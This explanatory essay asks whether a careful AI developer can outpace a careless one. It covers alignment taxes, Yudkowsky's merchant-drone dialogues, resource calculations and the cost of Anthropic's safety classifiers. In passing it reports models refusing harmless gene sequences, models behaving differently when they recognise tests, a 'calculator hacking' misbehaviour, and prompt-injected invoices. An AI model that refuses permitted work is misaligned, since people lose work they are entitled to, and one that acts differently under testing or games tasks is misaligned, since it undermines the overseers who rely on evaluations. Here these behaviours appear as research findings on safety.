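# Can a careful AI developer beat a careless one to market?

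## What the careful developer is trying to win, and why care takes time

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) compete to release their systems early, and it usually takes longer to make a system safe and secure than to make it work. A careful developer accepts delay or cost to make its product safe and secure before release. A careless developer releases its product as soon as it works in ordinary use, and leaves rarer failures and those caused deliberately for later. The same difference exists in any industry where a product can work most of the time but occasionally fail badly. It has drawn particular attention in AI because some researchers expect future systems to be capable of very great harm, which would make it important who builds them first.

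Suppose two firms start on the same day to build the same product, an assistant program that reads a customer's email and pays the bills it finds there. After a year both have a version that reads real invoices and pays the right amounts. One firm ships. The other spends six more months testing what happens when a stranger sends a forged invoice, or an email containing instructions meant for the program instead of its owner. During those months its rival has the market to itself, and most of the rival's customers have no trouble and see no reason to wait. The careful firm may find the customers gone by the time it ships, but to keep pace it would have to skip the extra testing that sets it apart from its rival.

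A head start is how much earlier one developer began than another. Neither firm in the example has one, but if the careful firm had begun six months earlier, both products would have gone on sale together. A lead is the time by which one developer's best system is ahead of the next developer's at a given moment. A resource advantage is the ratio of one developer's money, staff or computing power to its rival's, so a firm with twice as many engineers has an advantage of two in staff. Extra staff can shorten work that people can divide among themselves, but not serial work, whose steps must happen in order, such as making a repair and then testing it.

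### Three different prizes

The most familiar prize is customers and the revenue they bring. Firms often report this revenue as a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, not revenue booked over a year. A first-mover advantage is the benefit of reaching a market first. In the encyclopedia entry *first mover advantage*, the management scholar Marvin Lieberman lists four market conditions that can sustain this advantage and holds that a pioneer needs at least one. The pioneer may have technology it can keep to itself, or may be able to seize scarce resources early. Customers may face switching costs (the money and trouble of changing supplier), or the product may become more useful as more people use it, which economists call a network effect.

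Where none of these holds, entering the market later can be better. The pioneer pays to teach buyers what the product is for and makes the expensive mistakes, while the follower waits until it is clear which design most people want. Lieberman also warns that the historical record makes pioneers look more successful than they were, because sources often go back only as far as the first firm that succeeded and miss earlier ones that failed.

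It is unclear how much of this advantage exists in AI. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, point out that an early leader could secure hardware, data or skilled researchers before they become scarce. They also concede that the advantage may turn out to be weak, in which case companies would have less reason to cut safety for speed. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, an essay on what developers give up to make AI systems safe, observes that switching costs are particularly low for customers who use a model through an API. Low switching costs help a late entrant with a good product, but they also hurt a careful developer whose precautions make its product more expensive or less useful, because its customers can easily leave.

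Having the most capable system is a separate goal. A frontier model is an AI model about as capable as the best that exist at the time, and the developer with the best one may not have the most customers. It may charge too much, or it may not have released the model. A rival can take the lead whenever it finishes a new model, so a developer that loses the lead has usually lost it only temporarily.

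The remaining prize is being the first to develop a capability that could do great harm. Askell and colleagues give the example of a company that suddenly develops a system for attacking and defending computer networks that is more than a decade ahead of everyone else's. The company could use it to undermine competitors or seize resources without waiting for customers to judge the product.

Finishing first can matter more in AI than in ordinary commerce. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, separates competition over performance, cost and date. He imagines a scenario in which the first AI system to pass some threshold improves so fast that its owner gains control over everyone else. A rival system that is twice as capable and costs half as much, but takes 100 days longer to build, loses. In a second scenario, AI systems take over the economy gradually, across several decades,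 with no single owner in command. There, the system with the best combination of performance and price wins, and the date hardly matters. Kokotajlo offers both scenarios as illustrations and does not claim that either is the most likely.

A late entrant can therefore win the customers and still lose the race that matters most for safety. Customers can change their minds next year, but if a careless developer's system causes an irreversible disaster or gives its owner a decisive hold over everyone else, a better product six months later comes too late to help. The careful developer is also in a weaker position even when it arrives first, because a careless system can still follow. The careful developer has to use its lead, for example to build defences or persuade governments to act.

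The strength of this argument depends on whether the race has anything like a finishing line. Askell and colleagues call the case for a finishing line speculative and describe an alternative, a perpetual race in which companies keep trying to stay ahead of one another. A perpetual race gives the careful developer more chances to recover, but the pressure to hurry remains. Kokotajlo argues that a slow race doesn't guarantee safety either. When dates matter little, he says, competition over price and performance is likely to be fierce, and a developer may gain a small edge in both by sacrificing something people value. He suggests hoping for a race in which the date matters moderately.

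### Where the extra time goes

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on the risks of advanced AI, put the reason for the delay briefly. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, argued that a safe system needs extra code and extra testing and rules out some of the fastest ways of doing things. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means a system able to do most kinds of intellectual work, and aligning it means making it act as its developers intend.)

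For the bill-paying assistant, the careful firm has more parts to build: a check on who sent each invoice, a record of every payment, and a way to stop the program in the middle of a task. The quickest design gives the program full access to the customer's bank account. A firm that worries about forged instructions cannot use that design, so its engineers have to build a more limited one that still does the job. Testing takes longer because the firm must try unusual and hostile messages as well as typical ones, and each failure leads to a repair and another round of tests. Approval is also slower because somebody outside the product team reviews each important change and can refuse it.

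Care can also mean selling a product that does less. The firm might launch an assistant that pays only companies the customer has paid before, and add new payees once it trusts the checks. That brings the launch forward, but the rival sells the missing function in the meantime. Askell and colleagues give the examples of limiting the speed of self-driving cars, which reduces performance, and refusing to build certain facial recognition systems, which reduces revenue.

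Safety work takes extra time and computing power and leads to lost sales. Researchers usually call this combined burden the alignment tax or safety tax. *Alignment Tax*, a reference entry on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for technical safety research, explains that the word "tax" covers developers' time, computing power and reduced performance as well as money. The tax can range from zero, which leaves a developer no reason to build an unsafe system, to so high that making the system safe destroys all of its performance.

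*Distinguishing three alignment taxes* divides the cost more finely:

- A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with the same model before the safety work. One way to measure it is by the extra computing power that the model needs at the time of use to win the ability back. If it must always write two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%.
- A development tax is the researchers' time, computing power and paid human feedback that go into the work.
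- A time-to-deployment tax is the time on the calendar between a trained model and one safe enough to release.

A rich developer can absorb a development tax and can subsidise a slower or more expensive model for a while. It is harder to shorten delays with money, because much of the work has to be done in sequence. Teams collect example prompts and answers, train the model on them, gather people's comparisons of the results, train again on those comparisons, and then have people evaluate the model, making repairs along the way. According to the essay, each day of delay also loses sales to customers who would have paid for the unaligned version.

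However, some of what is called safety work is ordinary product work. After its initial training, a model is hard to use because it does not reliably do what people ask. OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models to follow instructions, and most of its customers preferred them to models of similar size without that training. A careless developer also does this work because buyers notice the result, but it skips the safety work that buyers do not notice.

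### Why a buyer often cannot see the difference

Someone who tries the two bill-paying assistants for an afternoon will probably find that both work. An afternoon's trial consists of ordinary requests, and the careful firm spent its six months on other things.

Even a large safety test can miss a rare failure that will occur often after release, because the test covers far fewer requests than the released model handles. If each request has a probability *p* of causing a failure, the chance of seeing at least one failure in *n* requests is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *p* is one in a million, a test of 1,000 requests has about one chance in a thousand of revealing the problem, while a service that handles a billion requests a day will produce about a thousand failures daily. These request volumes are realistic. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025)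 puts typical safety tests at hundreds to thousands of requests and the use of released models at billions a day.

Hostile users make the problem worse, because they search for the requests most likely to succeed and can repeat them. Jones and colleagues found that a model that nearly always refuses a request for dangerous information may still answer it if someone sends it often enough. They also showed that extra work can narrow the gap. They measured how likely each test request was to produce a bad answer, even when it had not yet done so, and extrapolated from the worst cases. From 900 requests, they forecast the risk of misuse across 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. Such forecasts are useful to a developer willing to do the work, though one within a factor of ten can still be far off.

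Tests before release have other weaknesses besides their size. In the OpenAI study *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) name three: the tests cover too few uses, their prompts are unrepresentative, and models can sometimes recognise them as tests and behave differently. The team instead took real conversations from an earlier model, removed identifying details and had the new model write the next reply. This generally predicted changes in bad behaviour better than the company's older tests did. But for GPT-5.4 it predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies of a misbehaviour the team calls "calculator hacking", and the rate after release was 35.2. The team traces most of the error to differences between the simulation and the live service, which engineers may be able to fix. Even at the higher rate, an ordinary user would meet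 the problem about once in 2,800 replies.

Buyers seldom have comparable evidence. Outsiders can run a weaker version of the OpenAI test on public collections of chats, but few customers will do so before choosing an assistant. Askell and colleagues compare customers to airline passengers, who cannot judge the software that flies the plane. People who cannot tell a safe product from an unsafe one will not pay more for the safe one, and they have even less reason to when the harm would fall on someone else.

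Drug makers face the same temptation to hurry, but Askell and colleagues think that regulation, legal liability and market pressure together keep the safety of medicines from falling below an acceptable level. All three are weaker for AI developers. If one developer slows down unilaterally, its rivals have time to get ahead, whereas a common rule binding every developer would delay the careless firm just as much.

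### How a model reaches the public

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes AI development as a series of often overlapping stages. Care can add time at each stage.

| Stage | What the developer does | Where a delay can fall |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Collects and filters data, then runs the first and usually most compute-intensive stage of training, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips | Removing dangerous material from the data; postponing the run until security is good enough |
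| Further training | Refines the model with chosen examples and with rewards for good answers | Extra rounds to correct unsafe behaviour; a pause if the training itself proves risky |
| Testing | Measures what the model can do and how it fails, often in alternation with further training | Hostile and rare cases; outside testers; repairs and repeat tests |
| Internal use | Lets its own staff work with the model | Keeping the model from staff, or limiting the tools it can reach |
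| Public release | Combines the model with filters and other software and opens it to customers | Holding it back, or admitting a few users first |
| Monitoring | Watches for problems in use and updates the system | Restricting or withdrawing a function after a failure |

The stage at which a developer delays determines what it risks losing. A company that withholds a finished model from the public gives up sales, but its staff can keep using the model, perhaps to help build the next one, and the company may keep its full technical lead. A company that stops training also gives up part of that lead. Withholding a model from customers does little, however, to address dangers that arise inside the company, where a capable system may already be in use and, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, outsiders can see very little.

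### What counts as careful

Almost every AI developer describes itself as responsible, so conduct is better evidence than self-description. Askell and colleagues say responsible development includes a willingness to delay a release until the developer has established that the product is safe, and to abandon projects that cannot meet a high standard. They add that developers can be responsible to different degrees. An outsider can look for delays that a developer accepted and safeguards that it paid for. Safeguards are measures that limit what a released model will do or who may use it, such as filters, monitoring and restricted access.

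A delay counts as care when the product already worked and the developer held it back or changed it for safety. A company may also be late because it ran short of chips or its model was poor, and may afterwards call the delay prudence. Accidents are also an unreliable measure of care, because a careful firm can have a rare failure early while a careless one goes years without one. And a developer can change its conduct during the race. If the firm with the safer bill-paying assistant drops its hostile tests in the fourth month to win back customers, it may catch up, but it will no longer be a careful developer.

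## The merchant drone thought experiment and the resources a careful entrant needs

Yudkowsky set out the careful developer's dilemma in 2017 in two fictional conversations between Amber, an investor, and Coral, a computer security professional. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, published both. In *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, Amber doubts that security needs to be a separate topic for programmers. In *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, she returns two days later, worried about a startup she has invested in, which has raised 100 million dollars to build merchant drones. The drones would fly around countries with poor markets, buying and selling goods and using machine learning to work out prices.

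The people at the startup plan to think about security once they have a prototype and a small pilot market. When Amber asked the head of the project, Mr. Topaz, whether somebody might fool the drones into giving away money, he replied that of course nobody was going to program them to do that. He worries more about competitors and doesn't want advice that would slow him down. Amber fears that he will be first to market, that thieves will rob the drones' customers, and that the failure will ruin the market for years. She asks Coral how to prevent this, and eventually thinks of funding a safer company to reach the market first.

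### Coral's replies

Amber first suggests that if somebody builds an operating system that lets anyone in, a programmer can fix it by spending a couple of days adding a password. Coral replies that engineers have to strengthen every part an attacker can reach, then every part those parts interact with, and so on. She says a secure operating system is a different project from an insecure one and has to be less ambitious. Her example is OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers put security first. She says it can't do a tenth of what Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, can do, because its developers could not review that much code.

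Coral expects the secure version to take at least 50% longer to develop than a careless project with the same tools, ideas, people and resources, or two years longer, whichever is less. She calls this a very optimistic lower bound, and it applies to a new kind of product, for which nobody has yet worked out the right precautions. A team building something simple and familiar can look up how others protected it and reuse parts that professionals have checked.

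The words "whichever is less" matter for long projects. If the careless version takes two years, the careful one takes at least three, but if the careless version takes ten years, the careful one takes at least twelve, which is only 20% longer. The two limits, 50% longer and two years longer, are equal when the careless version takes four years.

Amber wonders whether a company with good security practices might work so cleanly that it finishes before its careless competitors. Coral thinks this unlikely because checking takes time. She adds that if everyone has the same tools and knowledge, a rival can copy any fast, careful method, skip the precautions and go faster still. If the safer drone company invented a simulator that could rehearse a year of trades overnight, Topaz could use the same simulator to remove ordinary faults without ever simulating a thief.

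Ordinary faults won't delay the careless company for long either. Coral says teams commonly fix whatever crashes the product in normal testing and then ship it, because they are already behind schedule.

A safer company that wants to overtake Topaz will therefore need "a lot more resources" than he has, or some other very large advantage, though Coral gives no figure. She also thinks money solves only half of the problem, because the company needs a leader with what she calls security mindset. Many good programmers have ordinary paranoia, meaning they imagine attacks and block them. A person with security mindset notices the shaky assumptions behind the claim that a system is safe, and changes the design so that less depends on them.

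In MIRI's dialogue, this skill is rare, and people without it have trouble recognising it in others. Coral gives the example of websites that require passwords to mix capital letters, lowercase letters and numbers. The rule impresses customers and investors, but it encourages passwords like "Password1!". Investors impressed by such a rule will probably hire a leader who talks well about security and does little about it. An outside adviser wouldn't solve this, because she would have to win an argument every time she wanted a precaution. Coral wants someone with the skill to be a founder, or at least a cofounder whom the others trust completely.

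If Amber's friends fund a second company and put another Topaz in charge, anyone who later tries to build secure drones will have two well-funded careless companies to beat. Topaz may also rush his product out if he hears that a competitor is close behind him, and Coral guesses that this could cut his chance of building a secure system by a factor of ten.

### Why small improvements to a careless firm count for little

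Amber argues that even raising Topaz's chance of success from 0% to 10% would be worth a great deal to the countries that need the drones. Coral answers that effort multiplies the odds, and she puts Topaz's odds at 1,000,000 to 1 against. If she and Amber are very tactful and get a few tips across, they may make success five times as likely, which would bring the odds to 200,000 to 1 against. His chance of success would rise from about 0.0001% to about 0.0005%.

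The same fivefold improvement raises the probability of success much more for a project that already has a fair chance. If the odds in favour of success are *o* to 1, the probability of success is *o*/(1 + *o*). A project with a 15% chance has odds of about 0.18 to 1. Multiplying those odds by five gives 0.88 to 1, a probability of 47%. The logistic curve in the dialogue's title plots this probability against the logarithm of the odds. The curve is steep in the middle and almost flat at both ends, and Coral advises working on projects near the middle.

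If rushing divides a firm's odds of building a secure product by ten, as she guesses, the harm also depends on the firm's original odds. Topaz was going to fail anyway, so rushing makes no practical difference to him. A firm with an even chance would drop to about 9%. Funding a safer rival is therefore least dangerous when the first firm is hopeless, and it can do real damage when the first firm is moderately careful and might have succeeded on its own.

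Coral has little evidence for her odds of a million to one. A commenter on *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* asks whether she could make a million such predictions and be wrong only once. Her advice to give up on Topaz depends on those odds. If his chance of success were really 5%, a fivefold improvement in the odds would raise it to about 21%, and trying to persuade him would be worth an evening.

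Coral accepts that many products don't need this much care. A company can sensibly fix faults as they appear if its software is not connected to the internet, handles no money or valuable data, and could not injure anyone. She also asks whether Topaz has limited what he could lose. His drones might carry little cash on any one day, the company might keep enough money to repay every customer, and staff might check paper receipts against the electronic records each evening. Amber says none of this is true. But a careful entrant could adopt these measures, and they may be cheaper than making the drones almost impossible to fool.

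Another reader in the thread, who had worked for a consulting firm that dealt with identity theft, makes a similar point about banks. Banks lose money to fraud every year, yet they spend less on prevention than security experts would like. That may be the right choice as long as the losses stay small and the banks can reimburse their customers. The argument for accepting a long delay is strongest when the first serious failure could be too large to repair or compensate for.

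### The same claim about AI

Coral is a fictional character, but Yudkowsky made the same estimate in his own name on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. He compares two imaginary AI projects that have similar computing power and the same ideas about how to make AI capable. The responsible project hurries where it can, while staying careful enough to have more than a 25% chance of producing an aligned advanced AI. Its rival takes every possible shortcut and produces an unaligned superintelligence, a system far more capable than any person. Yudkowsky claims that the responsible project will normally need at least 50% more serial time than its rival or two more years, whichever is less.

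The 25% condition makes the claim weaker than it first appears. The responsible project may still fail almost three times in four, so the extra 50% is the minimum additional time needed for a fairly poor chance of success. Anyone who wanted to be 90% sure would presumably have to wait longer. The claim also assumes equal ideas and equal computing power, so the figure covers only the delay caused by care. It doesn't show how much of that delay a richer developer could avoid by spending more.

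Yudkowsky supports the figure mainly with comparisons from other kinds of engineering. The best is a space probe, which usually takes a great deal of extra checking because nobody can correct it after launch. The comparison fits an AI system whose first failure would be irreversible, but not an email assistant that its maker can update overnight.

The other comparisons are less helpful. NASA has written almost faultless code for some projects at 100 times the cost per line, but a project can cost more without taking proportionately longer if many reviewers work at once. Yudkowsky guesses that OpenBSD's developers probably spend well over 50% more time on each function, but they also build fewer functions. He also compares nuclear power stations with coal ones, simple rockets with simple aeroplanes, and surgery on people with surgery on large plants, but the two jobs in each pair differ in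 many ways besides the care they require.

He also says that most of a rocket's cost goes into keeping it from exploding. But a rocket that explodes fails in ordinary use, so even a careless manufacturer has to solve that problem, and everyone can see when it hasn't. According to *The Wrong Kind of Lean*, an essay on how technology firms staff their projects, there were sixty space launch failures worldwide in the 1990s. One proposed explanation was that manufacturers had spread their experienced staff across too many projects. The essay covers the effects of cutting costs and hurrying but doesn't measure how much longer a reliable rocket takes.

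None of the comparisons is between two teams that built the same product with different levels of care. They make it plausible that strict safety demands add time, but the 50% figure is still one experienced pessimist's judgement. A commenter on the Arbital page defends the figure as modest, arguing that any experienced software manager would doubt that such a difficult system could take only 1.5 times as long.

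Yudkowsky's better argument for a long delay is that engineers seldom know in advance which part will fail. The builders of the Space Shuttle did not know that the O-rings, the rubber seals in its booster rockets, would be the weak point, so they could not have saved time by strengthening only the seals. A cautious AI project has to strengthen everything. It might train a second AI to inspect the main one, keep its work off rented computers, and stop whenever something surprising happens instead of trying patches until the system runs again. Some of his precautions require a person to approve each major action, and more computing power will not speed up that person's review.

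### How large an advantage the careful entrant would need

A simple calculation, which only illustrates the idea, shows what "a lot more resources" might amount to. Its inputs are invented, except for the 50%, which comes from Yudkowsky.

Suppose the careless rival needs *T* months from start to release. With equal resources, the careful developer would need *m* times as long, or *mT* months. The rival has a head start of *h* months, so the careful developer has *T* − *h* months to release on the same day. It must therefore work *mT*/(*T* − *h*) times as fast as it would with equal resources.

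How much faster it can work depends on how well it can use extra people and machines. Let *R* be its resource advantage, and suppose that speed grows as *R* to the power *e*. If *e* is 1, twice the resources mean twice the speed. If *e* is 0.5, twice the resources make the work only 41% faster, and doubling the speed takes four times the resources. The advantage needed for a tie is then

*R* = (*mT* / (*T* − *h*))<sup>1/*e*</sup>

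If a rival needs 24 months and care adds 50% to the work, the careful project would take 36 months with equal resources. If both start together, the careful developer needs 1.5 times the rival's resources to finish at the same time when *e* is 1, and 2.25 times when *e* is 0.5. If the rival has a six-month head start, the careful developer has to fit 36 months of work into 18, which takes twice the rival's resources when *e* is 1 and four times when *e* is 0.5.

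This assumes that more resources can shorten every part of the project. Suppose instead that *s* of the careful project's months are serial work. Extra resources can compress only the rest, so the formula becomes

*R* = ((*mT* − *s*) / (*T* − *h* − *s*))<sup>1/*e*</sup>

With 12 serial months and a rival six months ahead, the careful developer has six months to do 24 months of compressible work. It needs four times the rival's resources if *e* is 1, and 16 times if *e* is 0.5. If the rival's resources were Topaz's 100 million dollars, Amber would need between 400 million and 1.6 billion dollars.

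| Rival's head start | No serial work, *e* = 1 | No serial work, *e* = 0.5 | 12 serial months, *e* = 1 | 12 serial months, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 times | 2.25 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| 6 months | 2 times | 4 times | 4 times | 16 times |
| 9 months | 2.4 times | 5.8 times | 8 times | 64 times |
| 12 months | 3 times | 9 times | No amount is enough | No amount is enough |

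If the head start is six months and the serial work takes 18 months or more, the careful developer cannot tie, however much it spends, because the serial work alone takes up all the time it has. The cost climbs steeply before that point, so an investor who waits three months to decide may find that the price has doubled or quadrupled.

The rival's schedule is fixed in the table, although Coral warned that Topaz might rush. If Topaz drops more checks and finishes in 20 months instead of 24, a careful developer that started six months after him has 14 months left. Serial work takes 12 of those months, so the developer would need 12 times his resources if *e* is 1, and 144 times if *e* is 0.5. In economic models of AI races, each side responds to the other in this way.

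Following Coral's advice to attempt less would reduce the resources the safer company needs. Suppose it builds drones that trade only a few kinds of goods, which shortens its project from 36 months to 24 but leaves the 12 serial months unchanged. Against a rival with a six-month head start, it then needs two or four times the resources instead of four or 16, though it will have a more limited product to sell.

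### Work that more people cannot hurry

The answer depends heavily on how much of the work is serial, and nobody has measured this well for AI safety. Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, argues in *a note about differential technological development* that the serial part is the bottleneck. He imagines that aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. People can do 900 of these in separate five-year pieces, so 180 researchers could finish them in five years. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people are available.

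If AGI is 26 years away in this example, there is just enough time. Suppose somebody offers to complete all 900 years of the divisible research, but accepting would bring AGI forward by two years. Soares would refuse, because only 24 years would be left for work that takes 25. He says many AI researchers defend work that makes systems more capable by arguing that it also helps with safety, and he thinks most of them are making this bad trade.

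Soares expects the serial part to be large because some problems need new concepts before a big team can help. He mentions Einstein's general relativity, which he thinks someone had to spend years working out. Studying how existing AI models behave is easier to divide, since many people can make observations at once. He has also seen that talented newcomers to alignment research tend to pursue new directions of their own, so having four times as many of them will not finish the existing work in a quarter of the time.

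His numbers are invented, and he says his real view is more complicated. One commenter on the essay doubts that bringing AGI forward is the main thing to worry about. The commenter thinks the important period runs from when people understand roughly how to build AGI to when a system becomes strongly superintelligent. Keeping today's systems close to what is technically possible might lengthen that period, in which case some faster progress now could give safety researchers more time when they most need it.

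Evidence from economics supports Soares on the general principle, though not on the numbers. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) points out that a robot factory that brought in every engineer in the world for ten minutes would not double its productivity in that time, because somebody would have to find an improvement, install it and test it, probably several times over. AI research has the same difficulty. Some calculations in each training run must wait for earlier ones, and a million researchers are useful only if they can avoid repeating one another's work.

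Trammell's argument also affects the exponent *e*. The formula assumes that every doubling of resources helps as much as the last one, and standard models of economic growth assume something similar. He thinks today's tools can absorb only so much research effort. If so, *e* falls as a project grows, and a developer with 16 times its rival's resources may gain much less from them than the table shows. Trammell says researchers have barely studied the size of the effect, and he proposes giving a fixed problem to larger and larger groups of AI agents to see when the extra ones stop helping.

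Better tools could also shorten some serial work. Faster chips would speed up each training run, and AI systems that do research can share code and notes without years of training. But a careless rival can buy the same chips and use the same AI systems, so these improvements help the careful developer catch up only if they shorten safety work more than other work.

### A year's lead, and keeping it secret

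A careful developer that is already ahead has a much easier task than one that has to catch up. In the two-year example, care adds 12 months, so a careful developer with equal resources that began 12 months before its rival would finish at the same time. With any further advantage, it would finish first. It could also begin the serial work before the race became close.

MIRI itself concluded that a careful group would have to be ahead. A note on *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead*, a July 2017 list of possible setbacks, says that humanity needs a highly safety-conscious group with a large resource advantage over the others, enough that it can hope to reach AGI with more than a year of lead. The group must also keep its methods secret, by not publishing them and by guarding against leaks and theft, or it will immediately lose whatever technical lead it has.

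The list describes how a team might use up a year. In its example, a reckless company could have a system improving itself within 12 months. The engineers try to add an alarm for dangerous thoughts, but they can't interpret the system's thoughts well enough. They try to change one part by hand, and a distant part of the system breaks. To make the system easy to inspect, they may have to redesign and retrain it, which takes many months, and only then can they find out what else is wrong. The list describes these examples as narrow and unrepresentative, so they can't be used to estimate an average delay.

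Secrecy protects the careful developer's one-year head start because copying is quicker than inventing. In the same two-year example, suppose that the careful developer begins 12 months early, but the rival then steals its methods and saves six months. The rival now finishes six months ahead, because the theft has halved the careful developer's head start without reducing its safety work.

A developer that hides its design from competitors also hides it from most of the people who could find its mistakes. In Coral's profession, computer security, she says that when somebody proposes a new way to secure a system, everyone traditionally gathers round to look for reasons it might not work. The developer might show outsiders its safety methods and keep the rest private, but the two are hard to separate if safety runs through the whole design.

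MIRI did not think that any existing project was good enough. In a 2017 strategy summary, which Rob Bensinger of MIRI quotes in the discussion under *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (Yudkowsky, 2022), it called for trustworthy leadership, security mindset, secrecy, resources and a lead long enough to allow for safety work. It also said that developers could not make most kinds of AGI safe afterwards without delays of several years. MIRI advised choosing an understandable design early and building the least capable system that would do the job, the same minimalism that Coral admires in OpenBSD.

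### Can careful work be the faster way?

Google's work on Android, its large phone operating system, is evidence that a precaution can save time. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) describes the company's use of Rust, a programming language that prevents many of the memory errors attackers exploit. Android also contains a great deal of code in the older languages C and C++. Google (2025) concluded that "the safer path is now also the faster one." The density of memory-safety flaws was 1,000 times lower in the Rust code than in the C and C++ code. Programmers also had to withdraw changes to the Rust code a quarter as often, and spent 25% less time reviewing them.

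This is a problem for Coral's claim to Amber that good security practice won't bring a product to market sooner. If she were right about every precaution, Google's programmers should have worked faster in the less secure languages. Coral also says that no programming language makes it difficult to write bad programs. That is true of Rust in general, but she overlooks how much Rust does to prevent one important kind of mistake.

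Her argument about copying still applies. A careless company can adopt Rust, get the quicker reviews and skip the hostile testing that would have found other weaknesses. Once both companies use Rust, the careful one is slower only by the time it spends on its other precautions, so *m* moves closer to 1 but doesn't fall below it. It would fall below 1 only if the careless company didn't know about the better method or refused to use it. That does happen, and a company like Topaz's, which has no security plan, might be an example.

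Google's figures also cover only review times and withdrawn changes within one company, and a product's release date depends on much else. Programmers may have used Rust and C++ for different kinds of work, which would make the comparison less fair. The figures are strong evidence that one kind of safety work can make up for the effort it takes, but little evidence of how long safety work would delay a whole product.

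A reader commenting on *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* offers PayPal as an example of a company that dealt with fraud later and succeeded. According to this reader, PayPal's founders had not expected fraud to be a major problem, and the company succeeded largely because it learned to fight fraud well. PayPal bore the losses itself, which gave it an excellent reason to learn. Topaz's company would be under similar pressure if thieves began to empty its drones. The example weakens Coral's claim that a firm without security mindset at the start is doomed, but PayPal could survive its early mistakes and improve, and a company whose first large failure bankrupts its customers may not be able to.

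The same reader thinks Coral exaggerates how much of a system engineers must secure. Qubes, a security-focused operating system, keeps programs in separate compartments, so, roughly speaking, only the software that separates them has to be completely reliable. A drone company could similarly put a small, well-tested payment module between the complicated trading software and the cash. That might save the careful company a great deal of checking. The trading software could still make foolish purchases within the module's spending limits, so the company would have to decide how much it could afford to lose that way.

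A different objection is that some alignment work makes a product more useful, as it did with InstructGPT. A check that stops the drones from paying absurd prices would be one example, and Topaz has every reason to add it himself. Work that both companies do is part of *T* and adds nothing to *m*.

This therefore reduces the careful developer's handicap more when buyers notice a larger share of the safety work. The costs that AI companies have measured in their own products are a better guide to that share than the drone example. The share can also grow. If customers begin to demand proof that a drone can withstand thieves, Topaz will have to do the testing he meant to skip, and the safer company will have less of a delay to make up.

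## How much safeguards cost a frontier model

Yudkowsky's 50% is an estimate of extra time, but AI developers and researchers have mostly measured other effects of safeguards. They can measure how much computing power a safeguard uses and how many harmless requests it blocks, and they can test a model before and after safety training to see whether it became less capable. Effects like these delay a release only if the company spends months trying to reduce them.

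### Filters on requests and answers

Some of the most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It built filters to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version. The filters are classifiers, AI models that sort text into categories, here harmful and harmless. One reads the user's request. Another reads the answer as the main model writes it, and can cut the answer off partway through.

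The "constitution" is a list of what the filters should allow and block. For chemical weapons, it allows explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with acquiring restricted chemicals. The team used a language model to write requests and answers in each category, reworded and translated them for variety, and trained the filters on the results. If a new danger appears, the team can change the list and generate new examples.

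These filters added 23.7% to the computing power Claude used to answer requests, and they raised the share of requests it refused by 0.38 percentage points. With the filters, Claude refused more than 95% of attempts to trick it in an automated test, compared with 14% without them. An earlier prototype refused far more ordinary requests because the team put robustness first.

The 0.38 percentage point increase in refusals is uncertain. Anthropic's research summary, *Constitutional Classifiers*, reports that it was not statistically significant in a random sample of 5,000 conversations, where it amounts to about 19 conversations.

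A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) presented a successor in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They first added an "exchange classifier", which judged each answer together with the request that prompted it. This made the filter harder to fool but took 50% more computing power than the old system.

They then put a smaller classifier in front of it. The small classifier checks all traffic and passes about 10% of it to the larger one, so a false alarm at this stage uses a little extra computing power and the user never notices. Together with newer classifier models and more efficient software, this cut the computing power needed to less than a fifth of what the exchange classifier used.

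The largest remaining reduction in computation came from reusing work the main model had already done. A language model produces millions of intermediate numbers as it writes, and normally discards them. A linear probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds up the results to score harmfulness. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations for each token (a word or part of a word), compared with about eight billion for even a small separate model. In the final system, a probe scores all the traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier.

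| System | Computing power (old system = 100) | Requests refused | Serious breaches found per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old filters, as rebuilt for comparison | 100 | 0.073% | 0.019 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 0.009 |
| Small classifier in front of a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.009 |
| Final system, with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.005 |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the new filters add roughly 1% to the computing power used by Claude Opus 4, one of the company's large models. That agrees with the table, since 3.5% of the original 23.7% is about 0.8%. The company also claims an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05% of requests. But the team's rebuilt version of the old filters refused only 0.073%, and the drop from that figure is about a third. The saving in computing power is therefore much better established than the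 improvement for users.

An average over all traffic can also hide much higher refusal rates for particular customers. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports a test in which AI models were asked to screen gene sequences for dangerous ones. Claude Sonnet 5 declined to examine 37.6% of the harmless sequences and Claude Opus 4.8 declined 6.6%, while Claude Haiku 4.5 declined none. Some of these refusals may have come from the models' training and not from filters, but the effect on a biologist who needs the screening is the same.

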